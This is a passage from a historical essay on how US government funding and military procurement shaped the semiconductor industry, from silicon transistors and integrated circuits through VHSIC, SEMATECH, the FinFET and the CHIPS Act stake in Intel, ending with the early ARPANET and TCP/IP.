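Germanium kept the larger share of production until 1966, so the military did not move the whole industry at once. By the 1960s manufacturers also had a second reason to prefer silicon, which forms a tough, insulating layer of oxide on its surface that is very useful for making chips. They would probably have turned to silicon for that reason alone, but without the ten years of practice in purifying and working with it that military buyers had largely paid for. The Navy's preference for air-cooled engines worked in much the same way. In both cases the military pushed suppliers toward a design before the civilian market wanted it, and civilian users later had their own reasons to keep it.

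### Four military programs and two companies

Electronic equipment was becoming too complicated to be reliable. The Air Force's B-58 bomber had about twelve times as many active electronic components as the B-17 of the Second World War, and workers had to connect all of them. If a machine has 10,000 soldered joints and each has a 99.99 percent chance of lasting through a mission, the chance that they all last is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. Better transistors would not solve this problem, so engineers had to reduce the number of joints.

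Each service funded its own approach to making circuits smaller. The Navy had spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Tinkertoy, which stacked small parts under a vacuum tube so that machines could assemble them. By the time the program ended, new ways of making transistors had overtaken it. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963, mostly at RCA, on the micromodule, a similar stack with a transistor instead of the tube. The Navy turned to thin films, in which a manufacturer deposits resistors and capacitors on a flat base and then attaches separate transistors. All three methods saved space but still left many separate parts to connect.

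The Air Force wanted something more radical, which it called molecular electronics. A single block of material would do the work of a whole circuit, with no part identifiable as a resistor or a transistor. Scientists and the Pentagon's advisory group on electron tubes objected that the plan was based on what the Air Force wanted, not on anything physicists knew how to do. The Pentagon overruled them and found emergency funds, and Westinghouse began work in April 1959. Within a year the company was demonstrating a phonograph whose amplifier consisted of a few tiny blocks.

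By then Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had already built an integrated circuit. He had learned about transistors in 1952, when a previous employer sent him to a course at Bell Labs. In the summer of 1958 he saw that resistors and capacitors could be made of semiconductor too. Cheaper materials worked well enough for separate parts, but if every part were made of semiconductor, a single piece could hold them all. On August 28 he demonstrated a circuit made entirely of semiconductor parts, and on September 12 one on a single bar of germanium. Kilby knew that the military was interested in small circuits, but he had no government funding, and his idea did not fit any of the services' programs. The Air Force had hoped to do without distinct resistors and transistors, which his circuit still had.

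Kilby made his circuits by hand. Fairchild Semiconductor, a California company that eight of Shockley's former employees had founded in 1957, developed the means to mass-produce them. One of the eight, Jean Hoerni, invented the planar process for making transistors. A manufacturer grows a layer of oxide on a flat silicon wafer, cuts windows in it, adds impurities through them to form the transistor, and leaves the rest of the oxide in place as protection. Another founder, Robert Noyce, realized that metal lines on top of the oxide could connect the parts underneath, so manufacturers could add the wiring as a step in the same process. He applied for a patent in July 1959 and eventually won a long dispute with Texas Instruments over it.

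The Air Force quickly supported an invention it had not planned, though it did not give up on molecular electronics. It gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop silicon circuits, and later paid for a pilot production line and for a small computer to show what the circuits could do. Fairchild brought out its first chips in 1961 without government support.

In *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a 1965 report by Air Force Systems Command, General Bernard Schriever credited the chip's "birth and explosive growth" to good Pentagon policy, his own command's management and a spirited response from industry. He was right about much of the growth, but his claim about the birth is harder to accept. The report presents the integrated circuit as the first practical result of molecular electronics, although Kilby had built his circuit several months before the Westinghouse contract began. A 1977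 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Slomovic quotes, concluded that practically none of the major innovations in semiconductors had come directly from military-sponsored research.

Military demand mattered to both companies. Texas Instruments apparently had only military customers in mind when Kilby built his circuit, and many of Fairchild's early transistors went into military equipment. The services had made it plain that they would pay well for small, light and very reliable electronics, and in that sense they had a large part in choosing the goal. Engineers at the two companies chose the design, which none of the services had backed. Computer manufacturers also wanted smaller and more reliable circuits, so the goal was not purely military.

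In 1964, when he was running Fairchild's semiconductor business, Noyce wrote that some new technology had come directly from military research money, but much more had come from research that companies paid for because the military's support had encouraged them. He estimated that $2 million of initial government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development. He did not explain how he had arrived at this estimate, and companies would have spent some of that money anyway. The military market also gave suppliers a reason to finish developing the chips and build the capacity to make them.

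### Minuteman II, Apollo and the idea of a prize

Civilian customers were doubtful about integrated circuits at first. IBM, which in 1960 was the biggest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided not to use them in its System/360 computers. NASA and the Air Force took the risk instead. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of the Apollo spacecraft's MIT-designed guidance computer would use integrated circuits. Soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, an improved version of its main long-range nuclear missile.

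The Air Force wanted Minuteman to fly farther with the same payload. Developing a more powerful rocket would have been a major program in itself. The alternative was to make the guidance electronics lighter. Autonetics, the guidance contractor, considered thin films, micromodules and integrated circuits, and recommended integrated circuits. So even here the government set a requirement and a private company picked the technology, passing over two that the Army and Navy had paid to develop.

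Mowery compares the prospect of military procurement contracts to a prize. An agency that funds research has to choose a method in advance, and it pays whether or not the method works. With a prize, it describes the result it wants and pays whoever achieves it. Texas Instruments put its own money into the integrated circuit because it expected the military to buy a product that met its needs, and the company would have borne the loss if Kilby had failed.

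The comparison isn't exact, because nobody had announced a reward for an integrated circuit and the services were spending heavily on their preferred methods at the same time. Slomovic, drawing on work by the economist Richard Levin, notes that the services also made payments while the work was still going on and told suppliers in detail how the chips performed. But the comparison does explain how the military could affect the industry so much after backing the wrong designs. Its officers didn't need to know how to make a good circuit as long as they could recognize one and pay for it.

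### How much of the output the government bought

The shares below come from the economist John Tilton's 1971 study of the industry. He estimated the government's purchases for 1962 to 1964 and took the later figures from official surveys. The column for other buyers is the difference between the first two columns.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
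|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government bought more chips every year. Its share fell because other customers, who had bought almost nothing in 1963, were spending nearly $200 million a year by 1968. Even Noyce did not expect this to happen so fast. He thought in 1964 that military and space projects might still take 55 percent of output in 1970. (The share kept falling after 1968, and by 1980 the Pentagon was paying for a special program, VHSIC, to get the advanced chips it wanted.)

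The figure for 1965 is uncertain. Mowery also gives a series that divides sales by end use, in which the government's share that year is only 55 percent. Both series put total sales at $79 million, so they differ in how they divide sales among customers, possibly because they classify chips for government computers differently.

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) says that Apollo and Minuteman used over 95 percent of all chips made in 1965, but neither series fits that claim. The two projects made up only part of government purchases, so their share must have been lower than the government's. Counting chips instead of dollars is unlikely to close the gap, because the military tended to pay more per chip. A share of about 95 percent fits 1963 much better. By 1965, civilian firms were buying between a quarter and a half of the output, and one small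 company, Scientific Data Systems, had been selling a computer with integrated circuits since 1964.

### What the early orders did to costs

Tilton found that the cost of making these early devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time a manufacturer's cumulative output doubled. At 25 percent per doubling, four doublings would reduce the unit cost to about 32 percent of its starting level. The figure would be 41 percent at the low end of Tilton's range and 24 percent at the high end.

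Four doublings multiply the original output by sixteen, which is easy early on and hard later. A company that has made 1,000 chips completes all four with an order for 15,000 more. For a company that has made 100,000, the same order is only a fifth of one doubling and lowers costs by about 6 percent. The timing of the government's orders therefore mattered a great deal. The government spent only $54 million on integrated circuits from 1962 to 1964, less than half of what it spent in 1968 alone, but it spent that money when each order could make the next chip much cheaper.

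By a rough estimate, government purchases saved the industry less than two years. The government bought $111 million of the $140 million in chips sold through 1965. If it had bought none and everyone else had bought the same amount as they did, total output through 1965 would have been about a fifth of the real figure. That is a little over two doublings fewer, so chips would have cost nearly twice as much. Purchases by other customers would have reached $140 million some time in 1967.

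These figures are in dollars, and the government probably paid higher prices, so they probably overstate its share of the chips made. But the larger error is probably that they understate the government's effect, because civilian customers bought chips in 1965 and 1966 at prices that military orders had already brought down. They bought none at 1962 prices. Without the government, the delay could therefore have been much longer than two years, though nobody can say how long.

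All of this concerns the rate of progress rather than its direction. Military orders would have affected direction only if civilian customers had preferred another kind of circuit that lost because it never got those orders, and it is hard to find one. Most of the cost of a chip came from processing the wafer and from assembly and packaging, so a manufacturer could put more components on each chip without raising the cost in proportion. Doing so made missile computers lighter and commercial computers cheaper. Military and civilian customers wanted much the same thing from the basic technology, even if the military wanted it sooner and would pay more.

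### Second sources and new companies

The military's second-sourcing rule required the second supplier's part to be electronically and functionally identical to the original. The first supplier therefore had to hand over its design and enough production know-how for the copy to match.

New companies often found this rule useful. A small firm with a new chip could reassure customers by letting a large, established manufacturer make it as well. It could also earn money by making another firm's chip while it looked for customers for its own. Mowery argues that the rule, along with AT&T's patent licenses, helped new firms enter the industry and increased the number of technical approaches that companies tried. This may have affected the technology's direction, but only by letting more people choose it, since no agency decided what the extra firms would work on.

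The services were also willing to buy from firms with little or no record as military suppliers, but they were more conservative about research money. In 1959, most federal research and development contracts in semiconductors went to established makers of electronic components. By Tilton's count, new firms such as Texas Instruments, Fairchild and Transitron received 22 percent of the contracts but made 63 percent of the industry's sales.

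The research money was not necessarily wasted. Some of those sales were to civilians, and a company's research can be valuable even if its competitors turn it into products, as happened with AT&T. But the gap suggests that officials were better at choosing among finished products than at predicting who would produce them, and the same was true of the integrated circuit.

### The AT&T consent decree

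AT&T's patents could have kept most of these new companies out. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, alleging that the two had monopolized the market for telephone equipment. The Department of Defense lobbied hard to keep the company whole because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. AT&T and the Justice Department settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to limit its business to telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to anyone except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing agreements with it.

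*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of the free licenses by counting how often other companies cited Bell's patents, since inventors have to cite the earlier patents on which they build. To estimate how many citations the patents would have received without the decree, the paper matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with about 70,000 patents by others from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before 1949. The two groups received citations at about the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents pulled ahead in 1955, the year after AT&T offered, in its talks with the government, to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. They stayed ahead until about 1960, when the average patent in the group expired.

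Citations to Bell's patents by other companies rose by 17 percent, or roughly 1,000 citations in five years. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, older companies. Citations did not rise in telecommunications, the industry at issue in the lawsuit. AT&T's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor could now use Bell's patents but had almost nobody to sell to.

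This is unusually good evidence that a government changed the direction of invention, because the effect was strong in some fields and absent in others. The case also led Bell Labs to shift its research toward telecommunications, the only business AT&T still had. But hardly anyone in the government had planned the main result. The Justice Department wanted competition in telephone equipment. Nothing changed there, and invention increased instead in fields that had little to do with the case.

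The decree probably did less for the transistor than for Bell's other inventions. AT&T had already begun licensing its transistor patents in 1952, for an advance payment of $25,000 that included a nine-day course on making the devices. More than 30 companies signed up. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) used the same kind of comparison for 72 of Bell's transistor patents and found that citations by others rose by about 135 percent relative to similar patents, with no further rise after 1956, when the licenses became free. Companies evidently cared more about access and training than about the price.

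The study acknowledges several limitations. The transistor was so exceptional that no other patent is really comparable to it. The study can't fully separate the effect of the licenses from that of the training. It also can't show whether the licenses led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made, or only brought them about sooner.

AT&T offered the 1952 licenses voluntarily, but the government was suing to break it up at the time, and its managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. For this reason, Gordon Moore, who co-founded Fairchild and later Intel, thought the lawsuit was one of the most important events in the industry's history. Bell's engineers also wanted to license the transistor because they expected to learn from what other companies did with it. So AT&T might have licensed it without the lawsuit, though perhaps to fewer companies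 and on worse terms.

### Europe and Japan

European governments also paid for semiconductor research. In 1952 Geoffrey Dummer of the Royal Radar Establishment, a British government laboratory, described electronic equipment in a solid block with no connecting wires, six years before Kilby made one. But no British company turned the idea into a product before American companies did.

The economist Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, points to several differences between American and European government support. American support was much larger, especially in the 1950s. Britain was cutting back its missile program just as the United States was expanding its own. European governments also spent more of their money on research in government and university laboratories, so most projects were unconnected to a commercial product, while American contracts paid companies for development work. European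 defense ministries gave most of their money and orders to established suppliers, which left little room for a newcomer like Fairchild.

This suggests that the way a government spends can matter as much as the amount. The comparison is imperfect because the United States also had a much bigger computer industry and many engineers willing to leave one company and start another. American firms might still have been ahead of European ones without Minuteman.

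Japan is a different case because its military bought very little. Masaru Ibuka, co-founder of the company that became Sony, licensed Bell's transistor patents in 1953, and by 1957 the company had a pocket radio that went on to sell more than 1.5 million units. Civilian customers could evidently support a large transistor business without military orders, and their demand steered it toward cheap consumer products. But Sony started with an invention that an American company had paid for and was licensing under pressure from an American lawsuit. The radio also used transistors that were already cheap enough for consumers, whereas the first integrated circuits were too expensive, and no country had a civilian industry willing to buy them in 1962.

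## Semiconductors after civilian buyers took over

By the end of the 1960s the US government was no longer the chip industry's main customer. Mowery puts the government's share of American integrated circuit sales at 36 percent in 1969, 20 percent in 1974 and 10 percent in 1978. As in the 1960s, its purchases kept rising, from about $150 million to about $210 million, but total sales grew much faster, from $413 million to $2.08 billion. By 1978 computer makers and industrial firms were each buying nearly four times as much as the government.

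The Pentagon still wanted advanced chips and still dealt with many of the same companies. If a government's influence over a technology comes mainly from being a large customer, that influence should have weakened in these years.

### A calculator maker's order

Noyce and Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel, which at first made memory chips. The next year a Japanese calculator company, Busicom, asked Intel for a set of custom chips. Most calculators then had circuits wired permanently for their functions. An Intel engineer, Ted Hoff, proposed a small general-purpose processor that would read its instructions from a memory chip, so that Busicom could make a different calculator by changing the instructions. The processor could also run a cash register or a traffic light. Intel began selling it to other customers in 1971 as the 4004, the first commercial microprocessor.

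DARPA later paid the Battelle research institute to study how this had happened, as part of a project on how the Soviet Union acquired technology. The resulting report, Kleiman's *The Microcomputer* (1975), drew on interviews with managers at all the major manufacturers. Kleiman found that the military had not funded the invention or bought the expensive first units, and that the companies had not had the military market in mind. By contrast, he thought the military had played a major role in the transistor and the integrated circuit. The only military contribution he found to the microcomputer was indirect. In the late 1960s the services had supported research on metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) circuits, the dense, cheap kind that let Intel fit a processor on one chip, and had bought some of the products. Because DARPA was paying for the study, Kleiman had no obvious reason to play down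 the military's part.

He does not discuss a military chip set that some engineers consider an earlier microprocessor. Between 1968 and 1970, a Navy contractor, Garrett AiResearch, designed MOS chips to calculate speed and altitude for the F-14 fighter. Others dispute that they count as a microprocessor, because the processor was spread over several chips. The Navy could evidently still get an advanced chip set built for one aircraft. But the design had little effect on civilian computing, because the Navy kept it from publication until 1998 and other engineers could not copy it.

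Civilian customers continued to shape the microprocessor. The instruction set of Intel's 8008 of 1972, the list of basic operations it could perform, came from a Texas maker of computer terminals. Most personal computers of the following decades used processors descended from the 8008. By 1975 the larger chipmakers were no longer looking for military work. Kleiman quotes a manager at the defense contractor GTE Sylvania as saying that these chipmakers wanted to sell microprocessors by the thousand, not design custom parts for short production runs.

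### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program

By the late 1970s the chips in American weapons were 8 to 10 years behind those in commercial products. The Department of Defense's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) Technology Availability Program Plan* (1986), written for Congress, gives several reasons. The military had only about 7 percent of the market, so manufacturers put commercial customers first. Its small orders spread the cost of designing a chip over few units. The officers in charge of weapons programs also avoided new chips for fear of delays.

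Weapons had also become slower to develop. In the late 1960s a new system took seven or eight years to get from research to production, and a decade later it took almost fifteen. A generation of chips lasted about four years. A chip that was new when engineers chose it was therefore obsolete, and often hard to buy, by the time a factory began making the weapon. A larger share of the market would have got the Pentagon more attention from chipmakers but would not have fixed this mismatch.

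The Pentagon started the VHSIC program in March 1980. In the first main phase, it paid six contractors (Honeywell, Hughes, IBM, Texas Instruments, TRW and Westinghouse) to build chips with features as small as 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), when 2 to 3 microns was normal. In the second, Honeywell, IBM and TRW had to reach 0.5 microns. The chips also had to withstand radiation and include self-testing circuits.

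The program measured processing power by multiplying the number of logic gates per square centimeter by the clock rate, which is how many times a second the gates can switch in step. The first target was 5 × 10¹¹ with a clock of at least 25 million cycles a second, or 20,000 gates per square centimeter at that speed. The second was 10¹³ at 100 million cycles, or 100,000 gates. Shrinking features from 1.25 to 0.5 microns makes room for (1.25 ÷ 0.5)², or 6.25, times as many gates, so the smaller features alone would more than account for the fivefold increase. The Pentagon was therefore mostly asking for chips that the industry was already moving toward. *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), the VHSIC Program Office's final report, confirms that the program's managers had expected the leading companies to work on such features anyway, and had meant to speed up that work and get the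 chips into weapons sooner. Radiation hardness was the main exception, because few civilian customers would pay for it.

The original plan was to spend slightly more than $200 million over six years, but the program ran for ten and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery judges that it still failed to meet its objectives, which he takes as a sign of how little influence the government had in a market dominated by commercial products.

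Defense officials judged the program more favorably. A task force of the Pentagon's outside advisers wrote in the Defense Science Board's *Optimal Planning and Execution of DoD VLSI Activities* (1982) that the program was making exemplary progress and should be the department's highest technology priority. Its chairman, William Perry, had been the Pentagon's head of research when the program began. The contractors later produced 38 working chip designs, and the program office says their prototypes came before equivalent commercial chips. One Navy aircraft computer had needed 51 rounds of chip fabrication to get 13 designs right. The VHSIC version needed five rounds for five designs, and each chip held almost nine times as many gates.

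Leonard Weisberg, who started the program at the Pentagon and was a vice president at Honeywell by 1990, estimated that it gave weapon designers advanced chips three to five years early. He also thought the contractors had put in at least twice as much of their own money as the government had. He was hardly a neutral judge, but his estimate of the time gained is compatible with Mowery's. If military chips were 8 to 10 years behind, a gain of three to five years would still leave them three to seven years behind.

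VHSIC's weak point was getting its chips into weapons, as Perry's task force had warned. In 1986 the Pentagon told Congress that military systems would be using the chips before the end of the decade. When the program closed in September 1990, the two examples its managers gave of early success were an aircraft computer due to enter production that year and an F-16 radar processor due in 1991. In 1992 a committee of defense advisers, with Jack Kilby as overall chair, reviewed the whole field in the Advisory Group on Electron Devices' *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy*. The review credited VHSIC with achieving its objective and speeding up commercial progress. It also found that the silicon in American weapons was years behind what anyone could buy commercially, and that special military chips could not match commercial ones in quality, reliability, performance and cost. These findings are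 hard to reconcile unless VHSIC's objective was modest.

The advisers recommended that the military buy ordinary commercial chips unless it had a compelling reason not to. Perry, by then secretary of defense, made a similar preference general policy in 1994. The Pentagon, which had tried for a decade to get the industry to build chips for weapons, had decided to design its weapons around commercial chips instead.

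VHSIC did change how civilian engineers work in one respect. The program paid for VHDL, a language for describing what a chip does and how its parts connect, which lets designers simulate a chip before it is made. An engineering society adopted VHDL as a standard, and the Pentagon required it for custom chips designed after September 1988. Engineers around the world still use it. They would have had such a language anyway, because a private company introduced a rival, Verilog, in the mid-1980s. But Verilog was proprietary until 1990, when competition from VHDL helped persuade its owner to open it up. The Pentagon probably had more effect through a language that anyone could adopt than through the program's chips.

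### SEMATECH

By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was worried that there might soon be no leading American chip industry to buy from. Companies in the United States that made chips to sell to others had once produced nearly all the world's most advanced memory chips, but by 1986 their share was under 5 percent, and Japanese firms had taken most of the market. The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) describes a military that could not do without the chip industry but whose orders barely mattered to it. Defense bought less than 10 percent of the world's chips by value and about 3 percent by number, so it was paying up to three and a half times as much per chip as everyone else.

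The board proposed that the Pentagon help pay for better commercial manufacturing by giving a consortium of American companies about $200 million a year. SEMATECH, which began in 1987, also had a budget of about $200 million a year, but the government paid only half. Its 14 founding members, including Intel, IBM, AT&T and Texas Instruments, had more than 80 percent of the country's chipmaking capacity.

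SEMATECH's members were supposed to share manufacturing methods, but they were competitors and never shared their most sensitive knowledge. The consortium gradually turned to helping chipmakers work with their equipment suppliers. "We can't develop specific products or processes," its chief executive, William Spencer, said in 1992. The members also drew up common plans for what the next generations of equipment should be able to do. The change was sensible, but it was the companies that made it, for their own reasons. By 1997 federal funding had ended.

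Whether SEMATECH worked is still disputed. American chipmakers and equipment suppliers began to regain market share in the early 1990s, and the defense advisers of 1992 called it highly successful. Mowery points out that much of the recovery came from trouble at Japanese companies and from new Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that bought American equipment. Some important American suppliers closed despite the consortium's help, and members did not always buy the machines they had paid to develop. Most members still kept contributing after the subsidy ended, so they must have found it useful.

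That last fact also makes it harder to argue that the members had needed the subsidy. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that members cut their own research spending by about 9 percent, apparently because they no longer had to duplicate one another's work. Firms that save money by cooperating have a reason to pay for the cooperation themselves. Still, American chipmakers had distrusted both one another and Washington, and they may have started cooperating only because of the offer of $100 million a year.

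### Chip design and the FinFET

DARPA had more influence on chip design, with less money. In the late 1970s Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox worked out simplified rules for laying out a chip, so that people could design one without knowing much about how a factory would make it. DARPA funded university groups that used these methods, and in 1981 it set up MOSIS, a fabrication service at the University of Southern California. Researchers sent in designs over a computer network, and MOSIS put many of them on the same wafer and had a commercial factory make it. For example, if the masks and processing for a run cost $50,000, one university might not be able to afford it, but 50 projects could split the cost and pay $1,000 each.

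Groups at Berkeley and Stanford used DARPA funding and MOSIS to build processors with a small set of simple instructions that each ran quickly, an approach called RISC. Most commercial designers were adding more complicated instructions at the time. Sun Microsystems based its processors on Berkeley's work, and John Hennessy, who led the Stanford group, co-founded a company to sell its design. In Britain, engineers at Acorn read the Berkeley papers before they designed the first ARM processor, whose descendants run almost every smartphone.

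This looks like a change of direction, although DARPA had not asked for smartphones or specified a processor design. IBM had already built an experimental machine of the same kind with its own money in the 1970s, so the idea did not depend on the government. But IBM was slow to sell it and had a large business in older designs to protect. DARPA gave the idea to people who had no such business and published what they found.

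DARPA's later transistor research followed a similar pattern. Shortening the channel that carries a transistor's current makes it harder for the gate to shut the current off, and by the 1990s many expected the standard MOS design to reach its limit. DARPA dates its program on the problem to 1995. The goal was transistors smaller than 25 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter), when the best commercial ones were around 250. An industry plan from 1998 still projected that transistors would not reach 35 nanometers until 2014.

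O'Reagan and Fleming (2018) interviewed the people involved for *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005*. Fabian Pease, who ran the program, wanted to know whether the answer would be an exotic new device. He received ten or twelve proposals, all for smaller versions of the MOS transistor. He funded a Berkeley team under Chenming Hu, which stood the channel up as a thin fin and wrapped the gate around it so the gate could control the current from several sides. Intel announced in 2011 that it would mass-produce transistors of this general type, and the other leading chipmakers followed.

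Hitachi had published a similar design in 1990, and the design's inventor, Digh Hisamoto, came to Berkeley to work on the project. Hu remembers sketching his own version on a plane, without relying on the Japanese work. Hitachi had still reached the basic idea without DARPA, and chipmakers would have needed something like it once the flat transistor stopped working. DARPA probably got a replacement ready several years sooner, and it did so without buying any chips, by paying for research that companies considered too far off.

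The government still influenced chips after it became a small customer, but it could no longer get manufacturers to put its needs first. The VHSIC program spent close to a billion dollars trying to regain that power, with limited success. With MOSIS and the FinFET, DARPA did not have to persuade anyone, because the results were useful to companies whose markets were far larger than the Pentagon.

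### The CHIPS Act and the government's stake in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion to subsidize factories and $11 billion for research, far more than the government spent on VHSIC and SEMATECH. The factory money mainly affects where companies make chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, received an award of up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. Those plants make processors that Apple, Nvidia and AMD designed, and that would do exactly the same things if TSMC made them in Taiwan. (Export controls have had a more direct effect on design, since they led Nvidia to make slower AI chips for China.)

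The research money could in principle do what DARPA's did. Some of it goes to the Pentagon's Microelectronics Commons, a network of regional centers for developing prototypes, and some was meant for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, according to the trade site I-Connect007. But in August 2025 the Commerce Department moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from the nonprofit running the center. The FinFET took almost 15 years to get from Berkeley's proposal to mass production, so it is too early to expect much from either the Commons or the center.

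The same month, the government became one of Intel's largest shareholders. It received 433.3 million shares, just under 10 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. Intel had already won that money, $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion under a program to make chips for the military in secure facilities. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its manufacturing business.

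Intel does not seem to have had much choice about the deal. In November, *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reported on court documents showing that the Commerce Department had told the company the deal was not a negotiation. The documents come from a suit that an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, has brought against the board and the department (TechSpot, *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation*, 2026). A judge is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. The stake has done well as an investment so far, but its value has fluctuated. It peaked at about $61 billion in June and was worth about $24 billion in early November (Phillips, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, 2026).

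The government got this stake without being a large customer. Its leverage came from money that Intel had been promised but had not yet received. Nothing in the announced terms gives the government a say in what Intel's chips do, but it could still influence the technology by helping Intel continue to develop advanced manufacturing. In July 2025, Intel had warned that it might stop developing 14A, its next advanced manufacturing process, unless a large outside customer committed to it. If the government's involvement keeps Intel from dropping 14A, chip designers will have an alternative to TSMC and Samsung, and they will still decide what to have made there.

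## The internet: from a defense network to a commercial one

The Pentagon had a much stronger position in computer networks than it had in chips by the 1980s. One of its agencies chose the goal, paid for the research and funded most of the early users, and the Pentagon owned the main network for twenty years. If a government can steer a general-purpose technology on purpose, the internet should be one of the clearest examples.

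### Packet switching

A telephone call in the 1960s tied up a line until somebody hung up. Computers communicate in bursts, so a line held open between two of them would be idle most of the time. Packet switching lets many computers share a line. The first switch cuts each message into short pieces, called packets, and labels each one with its destination address. Each switch on the way stores the packet, checks it for errors and sends it on by whichever line looks fastest at that moment, so traffic can go around a broken line. The last switch puts the message back together.

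The figures for the first large network of this kind, the ARPANET, show why short packets help. A message could be up to 8,192 bits long and a packet up to 1,024. The lines carried 50,000 bits a second, and a message typically had to cross about three of them. Sending a full message over one line takes 8,192 ÷ 50,000, or 0.16 seconds. If every switch had to wait for the whole message before passing it on, three lines would take 0.49 seconds. With eight packets, the second line can start work as soon as the first packet arrives, and the total falls to ten packet times, or about 0.2 seconds. (The designers had first considered lines of 2,400 bits a second, on which even a single packet would have needed 1.3 seconds.)

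Two people independently worked out the idea of packet switching. In the early 1960s Paul Baran of RAND, a research organization that then worked mainly for the Air Force, studied how a communications network could keep working after an enemy attack. Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory wanted people at distant terminals to get quick answers from shared computers. Baran's study is the source of the popular belief that the Pentagon built the internet to survive a nuclear war, but the agency that built the ARPANET had a different purpose.

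### Who chose the goal

That agency was DARPA, then known as ARPA. It was paying for computers at universities and contractors across the country, and each site wanted its own. Robert Taylor ran the agency's computing office, which also funded much of the early research on AI. He had three terminals in his office, each connected to only one distant computer. In 1966 he got about $1 million for a network and recruited Lawrence Roberts to manage it.

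*A History of the ARPANET* (1981), which the main contractor, Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote for DARPA, gives two objectives for the network. One was to learn how to connect computers so that they could interact in many ways, and the other was to make computer research more productive by letting sites share machines and programs. DARPA estimated in 1969 that duplicated effort more than doubled what the country spent on software. The armed services had the same problem as everyone else and expected to benefit, but Taylor and Roberts, who both came from research, had chosen the goal.

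Many of the sites did not want a network because it would take 10 to 15 percent of their budgets and let strangers use their computers. According to History of Computer Communications' *The RFQ and Bidding*, Roberts told them they would get no more money for computers unless they cooperated. Few government buyers have had this much power over a technology's users. ARPA had it because most of these users had no other funder on that scale.

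The agency was much less strict about how the network should work. Its July 1968 request for bids specified what the network had to do and left the method to the bidders. Twelve firms answered, though IBM and AT&T did not. Roberts chose Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a small company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over Raytheon because he thought its tight team would keep to the schedule better than Raytheon's layers of managers. BBN's records show that ARPA picked the company in the week before Christmas 1968 and that work began on January 2, 1969, although Ruttan dates the contract to early 1971. The first four switches were in place by the end of 1969, at three universities and a research institute in California and Utah.

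BBN changed the design where it disagreed. For example, ARPA had wanted each site to be able to program part of its switch, but BBN ruled this out to keep the switches reliable. The sites themselves had to agree on how their computers would communicate. A group of mostly graduate students took on the job and in April 1969 began circulating working notes called Requests for Comments, to which anyone in the group could reply. Progress was slow until Roberts promised a public demonstration for October 1972, which forced everyone to finish and test their software.

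Bolt Beranek and Newman attributes much of the project's success to this freedom. The work was unclassified, users paid nothing, and the network did not have to connect to any existing system. ARPA's control of the money also mattered. The agency funded both the network's builders and its users, so it could press them to cooperate.

ARPA decided to build a general-purpose network, but within four years its users had changed what it was mainly for. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), wrote a program that sent mail from one computer to another, though nobody had asked him to. By 1973 email made up about three-quarters of the traffic, while running programs on distant machines, one of ARPA's original aims, grew more slowly than expected. BBN called the popularity of email the largest surprise of the program. Janet Abbate's history *Inventing the Internet* (1999)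 therefore credits users with a large part in shaping the network.

### TCP/IP and the 1983 switch

In the early 1970s ARPA was also developing packet networks over radio and satellite, which the military could use to reach vehicles and ships. Each network worked differently. Robert Kahn, who moved from BBN to ARPA in late 1972, wanted computers on different networks to be able to exchange data. He and Vinton Cerf, then at Stanford, published a design in 1974 that became TCP/IP, the pair of protocols (sets of rules for communication) that the internet still uses.

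The ARPANET's first protocol was designed for a network that hardly ever lost a message, so it gave computers no way to resend one. A radio link to a moving truck loses packets all the time, so Cerf and Kahn made the computers at each end responsible for recovering lost data. Under TCP, the sending computer numbers its data, the receiving computer confirms what has arrived, and the sender resends anything unconfirmed. The Internet Protocol, IP, gives every computer an address and requires each network only to try to move packets toward it. Machines called gateways, now known as routers, pass the packets between networks. Because a network has to do so little, almost any kind can join, and people can add new uses without changing the networks or routers.

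The internet's design is probably the best evidence that military needs influenced its direction. Abbate argues that the design favored survivability, flexibility and high performance, which the military valued, over the low cost, simplicity and consumer appeal that a company would have put first. That flexibility later let the internet incorporate office networks, cable television lines and mobile phones, though nobody at ARPA was planning for them.

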